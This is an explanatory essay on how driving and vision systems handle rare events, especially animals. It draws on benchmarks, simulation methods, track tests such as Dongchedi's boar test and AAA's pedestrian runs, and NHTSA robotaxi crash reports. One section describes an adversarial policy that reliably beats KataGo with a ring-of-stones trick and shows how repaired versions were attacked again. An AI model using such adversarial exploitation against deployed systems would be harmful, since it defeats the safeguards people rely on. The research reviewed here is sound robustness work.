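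Good scores on older robustness tests have become hard to interpret. Those tests add blur, noise or fog to pictures, and large models learn from web pictures that already contain plenty of all three. A high score may therefore reflect exposure to these distortions during training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *LAION-C* by inventing six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as covering a picture with unrelated stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. They compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each picture for up to 2.5 seconds.

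The best models matched the best people on three distortions and beat them by a wide margin on the other three, including the stickers, which hide parts of the object. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this type. But the best model and the best person could differ from one distortion to the next, whereas a car has to rely on the network it has. One large network named 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those with stickers. Training it on the same six distortions raised its score with stickers to 67.4%, which again shows the effect of covering a distortion in training.

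The models also made their mistakes on different pictures than people did. On a scale where 1 means that two viewers make mistakes on exactly the same pictures and 0 means no more overlap than chance, the overlap between models and people was between 0 and 0.4. A network that is as accurate as people on average may therefore still miss an animal that any driver would see, or notice one that most drivers would miss.

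A high average can also hide large drops in particular conditions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) gave nine vision-language models multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 133 ways. The models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly when the pictures were unaltered. The alterations lowered Molmo2-8B's score by only about 2 percentage points on average, but the worst one lowered it by 34 points, from 88% to about 54%.

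The changes that lowered the models' scores most were different from those that look worst to a person. A slight blur, like the view through patterned glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while making the pictures much darker lowered them by 1.6. Larger models were not reliably better. The smallest Qwen model lost 26 points in its worst condition, and one with more than seven times as many parameters lost 29. However, all nine models were fairly small, and the study did not test people.

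Objects in unexpected places also caused errors. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models had to identify objects that rarely appear in the surroundings shown. LLaVA-NeXT-8B was right 19% of the time and Llama-3.2-11B 32%. The cow on the beach was an earlier example of this problem, and an ostrich on a motorway would be another.

Some tasks that seem trivial to people are also hard for models. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 47.6% at spotting items that stand out, such as one large circle among small ones. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested people and models on which of two objects a person in a picture was looking at. People were right 94% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Drivers use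 the same skill to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed them. Both papers test ordinary perception rather than distribution shift.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the low scores are weak evidence about the newest models. Large models now match people on many distorted pictures, and one family of models nearly matched them on strange poses by 2024. No single score shows that models match people in general, and none of these tests involved a car that had to brake for a moving animal.

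### The Go program with a simple weakness

The board game Go provides a clearer example of a system that performs extremely well on average but poorly in the worst case. Players place stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and it plays far better than any human.

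In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could check how that copy would respond to any position, and learned only from its own moves. Its training used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

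The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. A human expert can learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and even a novice can learn to defend against it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness and trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

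| Defence | Result against known adversaries | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start some practice games from positions based on the attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games to one new adversary |
| Use a different type of neural network | Not trained against any | Still lost to attacks of the same kind |

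The first defence came from KataGo's own developer. An adversary beat the defended version in 92% of games with a slight variation on the original trick, and training that adversary took 8% of the computing used for the defence. Another adversary used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Against the second defence, an adversary won 81% of its games after training with less than 5% of the computing used for that defence, but it was less effective when KataGo could examine more moves.

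To a person, the new versions of the ring attack look almost the same as the old one and are no harder to stop. KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training data, but not that a ring of stones can be surrounded in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program that plays only against copies of itself rarely explores positions that neither copy would choose.

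A very good average record did not rule out simple mistakes, and training on examples of a mistake taught the system to handle those examples better than it fixed the underlying weakness. A driving network could likewise be trained on a recording of a leaping deer it once missed, pass every test based on that recording, and still miss the next leaping deer.

The comparison is a much weaker guide to how often such mistakes would occur, because deer do not search for ways to fool the car's software. Suppose a network misses deer in one combination of posture and light, which occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. An opponent who could create that combination at will could make the network fail every time, but when it arises by chance, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate. A fleet that met 1,000 deer a day would still encounter the combination about once every ten days, and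 every car with the same software would have the same weakness.

Go is also simpler than driving in that it has fixed rules and a limited number of moves, which is why Tseng and colleagues expected it to be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness. But a car has the advantage of being able to slow down when a situation is unclear, whereas a Go player who waits gives the opponent another move.

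### Simulating danger

Simulation can produce far more dangerous moments than a fleet will record, and nobody gets hurt. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when that was most likely to expose a weakness in the car under test. Because crashes then happen much too often, each one has to count for less:

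estimated crash rate = average of (p/q) × c

Here p is the real probability of the simulated events, q is their probability in the simulation, and c is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deer bolts in front of a car on 1 in 100,000 real journeys past a certain wood, and on 1 in 10 simulated journeys. Each crash in a simulated journey with a bolting deer then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. A thousand simulated journeys would include about 100 bolting deer, compared with probably none in a thousand real ones.

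Feng and colleagues reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. It covers more dangerous moments, and because the simulated traffic is designed to expose weaknesses, it also gives some evidence about the worst case. However, it can only find weaknesses that the simulated road users can expose, and in this study those road users were other vehicles. Extending the method to deer would require a realistic probability for each thing a deer might do, and these probabilities would be partly guesswork because deer are so hard to predict.

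A driving network can also learn entirely through simulated self-play, in which it drives among copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a network this way over 1.6 billion km in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The network averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also beat earlier systems on tests built from recordings of human traffic, although it had never trained on human driving.

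That last result is evidence of robustness, because the recorded drivers differed from the copies of itself that the network had practised with. It applies only to planning and control. The simulator gives the network the positions of other road users instead of camera images to interpret, so the result doesn't show whether a car would detect a deer. KataGo's weakness after self-play is another reason for caution, because a deer behaves even less like a copy of the driving network than a human driver does.

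Generated scenes can also include sensor data. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, produces both camera images and lidar data. It is a version of Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a network that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. Developers can use such scenes to train a driving system on events that no fleet has recorded.

Training on rare events may also make a system more robust, depending on how varied the scenes are and whether what the system learns applies to animals that nobody thought to generate. Alcorn and colleagues generated a practically unlimited number of views of 30 objects, but the network trained on them still failed on most views of other objects. A network would probably learn more from a hundred elephants of different sizes, half hidden and in different light, than from a thousand views of one elephant,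 but only a test with other animals could show whether it had learned to respond to an ostrich.

Developers also have to decide what to simulate. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a list drawn only from past crashes leaves out events that could happen but haven't yet. They started with 588 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, then added news stories, personal experience and unusual events such as an aeroplane landing on a motorway. They sorted the causes into 15 classes that developers can combine. There are 105 possible pairs of classes and 455 possible sets of three, and each combination can produce many different scenes.

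Combining known causes can produce a scene that has never occurred, such as a deer running out while the car ahead is shedding its load, but every cause has to be one that someone has already listed. Saffary and colleagues accept this limit. They propose a way to organise tests but don't show that cars trained on the resulting scenes drive better.

In all these methods, the simulation differs from real driving. A simulated deer may reflect laser light differently from real fur, or run in a way that no real deer does. Simulated tyres may grip better than real ones on wet leaves. Even still pictures of rigid objects are hard to make realistic. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models of objects and kept only the 30 that looked most realistic.

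Feng and colleagues narrowed this gap by driving a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. This tested how the real car moved, but not whether its sensors would have detected the other vehicles, which existed only in the computer. A realistic dummy animal on a test track would narrow the gap further, although its movements would still be scripted.

### Reasoning about odd scenes

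A vision-language model may have learned a lot about ostriches from text and pictures on the web, even if no driving recording contains one. Given a camera image, it could identify an ostrich, infer that the bird may run in an unexpected direction and recommend slowing down. The web data thus adds coverage of events missing from driving recordings. It could also make the model more robust if the model applies what it has learned about large animals to one that was not in its training data.

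Gemini's score of 97.7% on rotated objects is the best result here, and it shows that a general model can recognise objects at angles where specialised networks fail. The errors with objects in unexpected places are less encouraging, because a driving system would need the model's help in just such scenes. Recognition also does not make the car safer if the model identifies an ostrich but wrongly predicts that it will stay on the verge.

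The other limit is the time available to respond. A slow network like Waymo's Gemini-based one could help when an ostrich has been wandering along the hard shoulder for ten seconds, but not when a deer jumps out 40 m ahead.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and slowing down

Another approach is to have the driving system detect when its training may not apply. The simplest detector checks the highest probability that a network assigns to any category. If that probability is below a threshold, the detector marks the input as unfamiliar, and the car can respond cautiously without identifying the object.

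A simple confidence threshold catches errors only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, the typical probability was 0.41 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, so confidence was somewhat informative. But when they showed another network random views of the seven objects kept out of its training, it gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.7 in 48% of views. Training on odd views of other objects reduced this to 33%. In one series of camera-trap pictures, a network mistook a bobcat for a cat with an average confidence of 0.82. A threshold would have missed many of these errors.

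Such a detector can still make a system more robust, because it doesn't need an example of every animal. But it has to pass on more than a warning. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't simply leave an approaching object unclassified, because it needs to know at least some of the object's properties to respond sensibly. General obstacle detection can supply the object's position, size and speed even when its category is unknown.

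The car can then slow down while it gathers more evidence about an unclear shape. For a car that responds in 0.5 s on a dry road, slowing from 100 to 80 km/h shortens the stopping distance by 20 m, which helps if the shape turns out to be a deer that runs into the road.

False alarms limit how often a car can slow down for unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the system checks the road ten times a second and wrongly flags the scene as unfamiliar in one check out of 1,000. At 100 km/h, that is one false alarm about every 2.8 km, or 36 in an hour. If the car drives the next 500 m at 80 km/h after each alarm, it loses 4.5 seconds each time, ignoring the time spent braking and accelerating. This would add less than three minutes to an hour's journey.

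The lost time is small, but passengers would not put up with 36 unexplained slowdowns an hour, each about as large as the phantom braking that Tesla owners complained about. Limiting them to one every 1,000 km would allow only about one false alarm in 360,000 checks. Slowing down less would make false alarms more tolerable but save less distance when the animal is real. One cautious car could cause more problems than several on the same road, since a driver following it may not expect it to slow for no visible reason.

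The car also has to be cautious before the animal moves. The detector can react to an unfamiliar sight, such as an ostrich on the hard shoulder, while there is still time to slow down, but it won't react to a deer hidden behind a hedge, because the hedge looks ordinary. To be ready for that deer, the car has to slow down because it can't see behind the hedge, even when every object in view is familiar.

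## How do current systems perform when a target is sent across their path?

Tests with a moving dummy show how a whole car responds, from sensors to brakes, when something enters its path. In a test published in July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi closed a highway and sent a dummy wild boar across it in front of cars using driver assistance. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test*, only a Tesla Model X avoided the boar.

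### The boar on the highway

Dongchedi tested 36 cars from more than 20 brands in up to six highway scenarios. Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, explains that each car had one attempt at each scenario and either passed or failed. One scenario involved a boar, and the other five involved stopped or merging vehicles and roadworks, two of them at night. Driving Enthusiast's *Epic fail 36 cars tested for ADAS safety in China shocking results* (2025) adds that the boar scenario also included a mock-up truck, which could have hidden the boar for part of its run.

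According to Supercar Blondie's *Massive safety test of Chinese vehicles examined 36 cars*, a Tesla Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down enough to avoid it. A few other cars slowed enough to make the collision minor, and a Mercedes C-Class broke its radar sensor. The Model X was the only car to pass.

The cars did badly in the other highway scenarios too. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* reports 44 passes in 183 runs, or 24%. That rate is probably a little too high, because only 183 of 216 possible runs took place. Some cars were too damaged to continue, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. Fifteen models passed no scenarios, while the Model X and Model 3 passed five each. The Model X failed when it drove into well-marked roadworks.

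Many of the systems swerved before braking, even with other cars alongside. Human drivers in simulators often do the same when they have very little time, but unlike these cars, which had sensors all round, they can't look in every direction at once. In the scenario where a stopped car was suddenly revealed, a Xiaomi SU7 began to brake, stopped for a few moments, then braked again and crashed. The software may have lost track of the stopped car for several frames and had to build up evidence of it again.

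### Was there room to stop?

Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests* gives the speed of the highway runs as around 120 km/h. At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 86 m to stop if it responds in 0.5 s, and 119 m if it responds in 1.5 s. To avoid hitting a boar standing in the lane, the car would need the boar to be detectable 2.6 s ahead with the shorter response time, and 3.6 s ahead with the longer one. Electrek gives neither the boar's speed nor its distance from the cars when it set off, so we can't tell from its account whether a car could have stopped.

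Avoiding the boar seems to have been possible, though difficult. The Model X avoided it, and the minor collisions suggest that other cars came close to avoiding it. A car that brakes hard from 120 km/h and hits the boar at 20 km/h is less than 2 m short of stopping, and it would have stopped in time if it had braked 0.06 s sooner.

Both results are useful evidence only if every car faced the same task. According to ChinaEVHome, some bloggers complained that the testers had used different speeds and following distances for different models. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 24 m less to stop than one travelling at 120 km/h, and responding 0.7 s sooner at 120 km/h would save the same distance. A difference in speed could therefore have determined which cars hit the boar.

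### What one attempt can show

One attempt is weak evidence of how well a car performs. The two Teslas had the same driver assistance, though perhaps in different versions, and only one avoided the boar. If each car avoided it half the time, exactly one would do so in half of all such tests. The three models from Aito, a brand backed by Huawei, were also inconsistent. The top model, the M9, passed three of six scenarios, and the M8 passed one of six. The cheaper M7 passed two of five, including one with a parked truck at night that the M9 failed.

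The evidence about the group as a whole is much stronger. The six scenarios had about 30 runs each on average. If 30 cars each had an even chance of avoiding the boar, no more than one would succeed in only about one test in 35 million. Even if each car had only a 15% chance, a result this bad would happen in about one test in 20. Most of these systems could not reliably avoid this boar under these conditions. Dongchedi reported no runs by human drivers, so the test doesn't show whether people would have done better.

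Critics also alleged that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standard conditions, and that the results applied only to these scenarios, not to the systems as a whole. CCTV, the state broadcaster, first described the test as a joint project with Dongchedi, then edited its post to remove any mention of its own role.

Carmakers mostly avoided arguing about the details of the test. CryptoCap's *Tesla outperform 35 EV rivals in a Chinese driver-assist system test* cites a Reuters report that HIMA, the Huawei-led alliance that includes Aito, declined to comment on the "so-called test". A manager at Voyah, whose cars were not in the test, said the whole industry has trouble recognising unusual obstacles and called for mandatory national standards.

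### Children running into the road

Dongchedi also tested 26 cars in nine city scenarios, and they passed 103 of 233 runs (44%). In one scenario, two scooters stopped to let four child dummies cross, and the dummies then ran out in front of the car. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that 11 cars hit the dummies. That matches Luo's figure of 58% stopping safely, which would be the other 15.

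Some cars detected the children early, slowed down before the children moved, and stopped when they ran out. The stopped scooters may have been a clue, as they would be to a human driver.

The systems handled children better than the boar, but the two scenarios differ in too many ways to show how much the training data mattered. The training data contain more children, and the city runs also took place in daylight at low speeds, where a car needs far less distance to stop.

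In another city scenario, a Denza Z9 ran over a child dummy and kept driving. Electrek reports that many cars kept going after a crash until the test driver intervened.

### Were the events missing from the training data?

Discussing the failures in Dongchedi's videos, Lu Guangquan, a professor at the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, said that dangerous long-tail events hardly ever happen and don't appear in any training data set, so the systems haven't learned to handle them. In his view, a learned model "knows how to drive but not why". He thought rule-based software would provide stronger safeguards because engineers could find the faulty rule and correct it.

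Unfamiliarity with the target only partly explains these results. The Model 3 recognised the boar but still slowed too little. In the city, 62% of the cars failed when a scooter changed lanes in front of them, even though scooters are common enough in Chinese traffic to be well represented in the training data.

TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) quotes a post, promoted by Elon Musk, claiming that Tesla came top despite having no local training data, which it lacked because of laws against exporting data. If that is true, a system can do better than its rivals on roads that are missing from its training data. But the claim comes from a company with an interest in it, and Tesla still failed some of the test's scenarios.

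Lu gave a different explanation for some of the city failures. If the drivers in the training data often ignore the right of way in a roundabout, the system learns to ignore it too. More recordings of the same drivers would not correct this. Hand-written rules aren't a complete solution either. In Tempe, a rule written by Uber's engineers made their test car discard the pedestrian's earlier positions.

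### Other tests with animals

GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports that the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute tested more than 40 popular models in 2025 in over 50 kinds of scenario, including animals crossing the road. The institute concluded that Chinese driver assistance had improved significantly, but the report gives no separate result for animals, so we can't use it to check Dongchedi's.

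Repeating a scenario would deal with the problem of luck, but the scoring method also matters. ASEAN CAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026) sets out how to score a car that meets the same test condition several times on public roads. Testers score each encounter, remove the lowest 10% of the results (always at least one) and average the rest. A car that handled a hazard well four times and ignored it the fifth time would get a perfect average. Removing the worst results makes sense for judging how smoothly a car changes lanes, but in a sudden-entry test those results are the most important.

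US rules don't require a test with an animal. The 2024 federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers vehicles ahead and pedestrians, so a carmaker can meet it without knowing whether its cars brake for deer.

### Pedestrians by night and in high-visibility clothing

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, describes a test with fewer cars but repeated runs. AAA drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that walked across their path at 5 km/h. It tested each car by day and by night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing and then in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that road workers wear. At night the cars used low-beam headlights on a track with no street lights.

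The dummy started moving 4 m from the middle of the car's path, about 3.6 s before the expected impact, when the car was about 40 m away. Even with a response time of 1.5 s, a car at this speed can stop in about 24 m, so avoiding the dummy was much easier than avoiding a deer that runs out on a fast road. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy in five runs.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
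|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four cars | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When AAA ran the night test in 2019 with earlier versions of these models, no car responded in any of the 16 runs. Six years later, the new cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing 60% of the time. But across its five runs, the Accord avoided the dummy twice, failed to respond twice, and once slowed to 18 km/h before hitting it. A test with a single attempt, like Dongchedi's, could have produced any of these three outcomes.

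High-visibility clothing helps human drivers see pedestrians, and on average it seemed to help the four cars slightly. But at night, the Accord gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy in high-visibility clothing at full speed in all five runs. An earlier study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which AAA cites, also found that some systems were less likely to recognise pedestrians in high-visibility clothing.

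Five runs per condition are too few to be sure that the clothing caused the Accord's misses. At night, the car responded in three of ten runs, all three with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothing runs by chance about one time in 12. The earlier study makes coincidence less likely. A plausible explanation is that bright reflective strips break up the human outline that a network has learned to detect, but AAA's test measured only whether the cars responded.

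The Tesla's results depended partly on the driver. AAA's test driver kept a foot on the accelerator until the car warned of a collision, then released it within half a second and did not brake. In daylight with ordinary clothing, the Tesla warned the driver in every run but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes gently when the driver releases the accelerator. In three runs it avoided the dummy, although it couldn't have stopped in the distance available at that rate of slowing. The slowing probably delayed the car by up to a second, which gave the dummy time to walk up to 1.4 m further and out of the way. In the other two runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

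At night, the Tesla braked automatically, but much later than the Camry. When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the Camry started braking 13 m away on average and stayed at least 1.4 m away. The Tesla, which had already slowed after the warning, started braking at 3.2 m and missed the dummy by less than half a metre in its four successful runs. Braking late reduces false alarms but leaves little room for error. AAA ran the test on dry asphalt, and on a wet road the Tesla could easily have hit the dummy.

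### A pedestrian without a crosswalk

A system can respond well to a pedestrian in one place and badly in another, even when it is given the pedestrian's exact position. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driverless system widely used in research. They ran it in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and gave it the true positions of all other road users, so any collision had to come from prediction, planning or control rather than detection.

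In one set of tests, a pedestrian walking beside the road suddenly started to cross in front of the car. In another, the pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk. The car was going 18 km/h in both. The researchers graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, using recordings of human driving to set the boundaries between grades. They left out trivially easy cases and those where no car could avoid a collision, and ran each of the rest three times.

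| Where the pedestrian crossed | Runs | Share graded high-risk | Collisions | Time until the car braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a crosswalk | 150 | 52% | 0 | 0.6 to 1.5 s |
| Away from a crosswalk | 99 | 45% | 78 | 1.0 to 3.1 s |

The crosswalk runs were no easier overall, since slightly more of them were high-risk. Away from a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 low-risk runs, even though these required only gentle braking. The car gave way in only six of the 21 runs without a collision, and in those it had started at least 25 m from the crossing point. In the other 15, it got past before the pedestrian reached its path.

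Autoware hit pedestrians who had started to cross when the car was up to 24 m away, although a car travelling at 18 km/h can stop in about 9 m if it responds in 1.5 s and brakes hard. Liu and colleagues conclude that Autoware braked too late and too softly. In some collisions its average deceleration was below 0.3 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. The paper gives braking times for only 38 of the 99 runs, presumably because the car never braked in the others.

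Because Autoware was tested as a black box, the results show what the car did but not which part of the code was responsible. The crosswalk results do show that the car could brake in time for a pedestrian. Perhaps the software predicts that people will cross at crosswalks, and elsewhere responds only once they are already in the car's path. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar weakness. Because deer cross anywhere, a system with this weakness could have a deer's exact position and still brake too late.

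Autoware also did poorly when an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It never steered away in 153 runs, and 109 of them ended in a collision. In longer simulated drives through traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers in Michigan. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so these figures are a poor guide to how the cars people can buy or hire would perform.

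They also sent a child dummy across the path of a real Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving, away from any crosswalk. The Tesla was travelling at about 32 km/h and had to detect the dummy with its own cameras. It avoided the dummy in all five cases, including at least one at each level of risk. This beats Autoware's result in a harder test, but a car that failed 45% of the time would still pass five cases in a row about one time in 20.

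## What have collisions with animals on public roads shown?

The researchers who sent a dummy child in front of a Tesla chose the dummy's path and knew when it started moving. After a collision on a public road, usually only the company has such information. Everyone else relies on dashcam video or the short report that the operator of a driverless car files with NHTSA. These are often enough to narrow down whether detection, prediction or braking failed, or whether the car had no room to stop.

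### The deer that stood still

In October 2024 a Tesla owner posted a dashcam video of his Model 3 approaching a deer standing in its lane on a dark highway. DeMattia (2024), in *Watch Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer*, notes that the video cuts off just before the impact and that the car did not brake, swerve or give an alert before then. According to Backfire News' *Tesla In Full Self Driving Hits A Deer Without Stopping*, the deer was visible for about one second before the impact.

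The rest comes from the owner, who said that Full Self-Driving was on, that the car hit the deer at full speed and that it did not stop afterwards. He also said that the deer looked like an uneven patch of road to the human eye. DeMattia thought the headlights lit the deer well enough for an attentive driver to have had a chance of avoiding it, but Backfire News thought most people would have hit it.

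That disagreement is mostly about distance. Neither article gives the car's speed, but at 100 km/h the deer would have been 28 m away, and a car that responded in 0.5 s and braked hard would still have hit it at about 84 km/h. The software may have been able to detect the deer earlier, because the original camera images usually have more detail than a clip on social media.

The car most likely did nothing because its software failed to detect the deer. If the software had detected the deer a second ahead, the car should have been braking hard for the last half second, even if it lacked room to stop. In Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, the engineer Sayan Mitra suggests that a small grey deer on grey asphalt, in line with the road markings, was hard for the network to recognise. He and another academic, William Riggs, thought Tesla might not have trained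 the network on enough deer seen from that angle. Both were judging from outside the company.

The software may also have detected something and classified it as a probable false alarm. The owner complained that the car made a dozen false stops a day. If he was right, the car needed better detection rather than a lower braking threshold, because it was already braking for nothing as well as failing to brake for a real deer.

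Owners have since posted accounts of their cars avoiding deer. Notebookcheck's *Tesla FSD avoids hitting a deer as NHTSA probes rosy claims* (2024) describes a car that braked for a deer at night at about 70 mph (113 km/h). In InsideEVs' *‘Neck Still Hurts’*, a driver was looking at his phone when a deer ran across both lanes. The car moved slightly to the left and stopped just short of the deer, braking hard enough for the seat belt to leave a mark on his neck. He credits Full Self-Driving, but the article also mentions automatic braking, so it isn't certain which function stopped the car.

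That deer was running and side-on to the camera, which makes it easier to detect than one standing with its back to the car. InsideEVs doesn't give the software version either. A few owners' videos and Tesla's claims for version 14.3 can't show whether a current car would brake for a deer like the one in October 2024.

### Dogs that ran out

On 21 May 2023, a small dog ran into Toland Street in San Francisco in front of a Waymo car, according to the company's report as quoted by Fudzilla. NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023) records that the car was going 37 km/h (23 mph) with a test driver in the driver's seat, and that the dog died. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had detected the dog but that neither it nor the test driver braked. A Waymo spokesperson said the dog's path made it hard to avoid.

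Detection therefore worked, but the software may have wrongly predicted that the dog would stay clear, or it may have had no time to act. The test driver didn't brake either, which is weak evidence that there was no time. At that speed the car covered 10 m a second, so if the dog appeared less than 10 m ahead, few surprised people would have reached the brake in time. But test drivers are used to letting the software act first, so this one might not have braked even with enough time.

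Waymo's report on a collision in San Francisco in November 2025 gives much less detail. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025) is probably the filing on the dog hit that month, although it mentions only a "domestic animal". A car with nobody in the driver's seat hit and injured the animal at 32 km/h (20 mph). Waymo didn't report where the animal had come from or whether the car braked, so nobody outside the company can tell which step failed. Waymo did release such details in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica.

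A Tesla robotaxi collided with a dog in Austin, Texas, in September 2025, but Tesla's description of the collision became public only in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the dog ran into an intersection from the right as the car approached a green light at 43 km/h (27 mph). The car slowed and steered left, but the dog kept coming and hit the bottom of the front right bumper. The impact pushed the dog into the path of a van, though someone later saw the dog running away.

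The car detected the dog and responded. It also steered in the direction the dog was running, as surprised human drivers tend to do. Steering that way would have avoided the dog if it had stopped. Tesla reports only one speed, so it isn't clear how much the car had slowed.

NHTSA's *Report 30610-11514* (2025) describes a harder case, involving a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In July 2025, a ball rolled out from between parked cars in San Francisco with a dog right behind it. The Zoox car, traveling at 21 km/h (13 mph), braked, but the dog ended up underneath. The human operator stopped the car and reversed to free the dog. A careful driver who sees a ball expects a child or dog to follow, but this dog was so close behind the ball that the warning was of little use.

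In Los Angeles in May 2026, a domestic animal ran out from the kerb, and a driverless Waymo slowed but still injured it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026). The table shows the distance each of these cars would have needed to stop if it had responded in 0.5 s and braked at 8 m/s². The speeds are those the companies reported, presumably from before the cars slowed.

| Collision | Speed | Response reported | Distance needed to stop |
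|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, dog, July 2025 | 21 km/h | braked | 5 m |
| Waymo, probably a dog, November 2025 | 32 km/h | not stated | 9 m |
| Waymo, dog, May 2023 | 37 km/h | none | 12 m |
| Tesla, dog, September 2025 | 43 km/h | slowed and steered left | 15 m |
| Waymo, domestic animal, May 2026 | 45 km/h | slowed | 16 m |

The Tesla would have taken 1.25 s to cover the first 15 m at its original speed, and a dog running at 8 m/s covers 10 m in that time. To be sure of stopping before it reached the dog's path, the car would have had to recognise the danger while the dog was still 10 m to the side. If the dog was already running in plain view, the car needed to predict that it would run into the car's path, but if something hid the dog, the car was going too fast to stop in the space it had.

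Vehicles often hide the animal. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822*, an animal came through a gap in a queue of stopped cars in Tempe, Arizona, and died when a Waymo hit it at 34 km/h (21 mph). In Phoenix, another came out from in front of a parked vehicle as a Waymo passed at 32 km/h (20 mph), according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10957*. A Waymo filing with NHTSA describes what appeared to be a cat emerging from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin. Quicker braking might have helped a little in such cases, but passing the parked cars more slowly would have helped more.

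In the collision described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120*, what appeared to be a cat ran out in front of a Waymo in Phoenix, and the rear of the car's driver's side made contact with it. The front of the car had already passed the animal, so braking could have made the outcome better or worse.

### KitKat and other animals that weren't running

In October 2025, a stopped Waymo in San Francisco pulled away and killed KitKat, a cat that had been under the car for several seconds. The behaviour of a bystander beside the car suggested that something was wrong. A faster response time would have made no difference, because the car was already stationary and could have stayed there.

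The system had to keep track of an animal that its sensors could no longer detect. Tracking software usually drops an object after it has gone undetected for a number of frames, because otherwise false detections would accumulate. At ten frames a second, an animal that hides for five seconds is missing from 50 frames. Dropping it is usually reasonable on the open road, but not beside a stopped car, because an animal that disappears at the edge of the car and doesn't come out is probably underneath.

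Engineers could make the car wait until it has detected the animal leaving. The car would sometimes wait for a cat that had already left unnoticed, but a false alarm does very little harm when the car isn't moving. Even a slight chance that the animal is still there therefore justifies waiting.

Robotaxi companies already had reason to worry about the space under a car. In San Francisco in 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 6 m. Riggs told Popular Science that the robotaxi had no camera underneath and that its engineers hadn't considered that this could happen. A sensor under the car could detect a cat directly, but it would have to stay clean.

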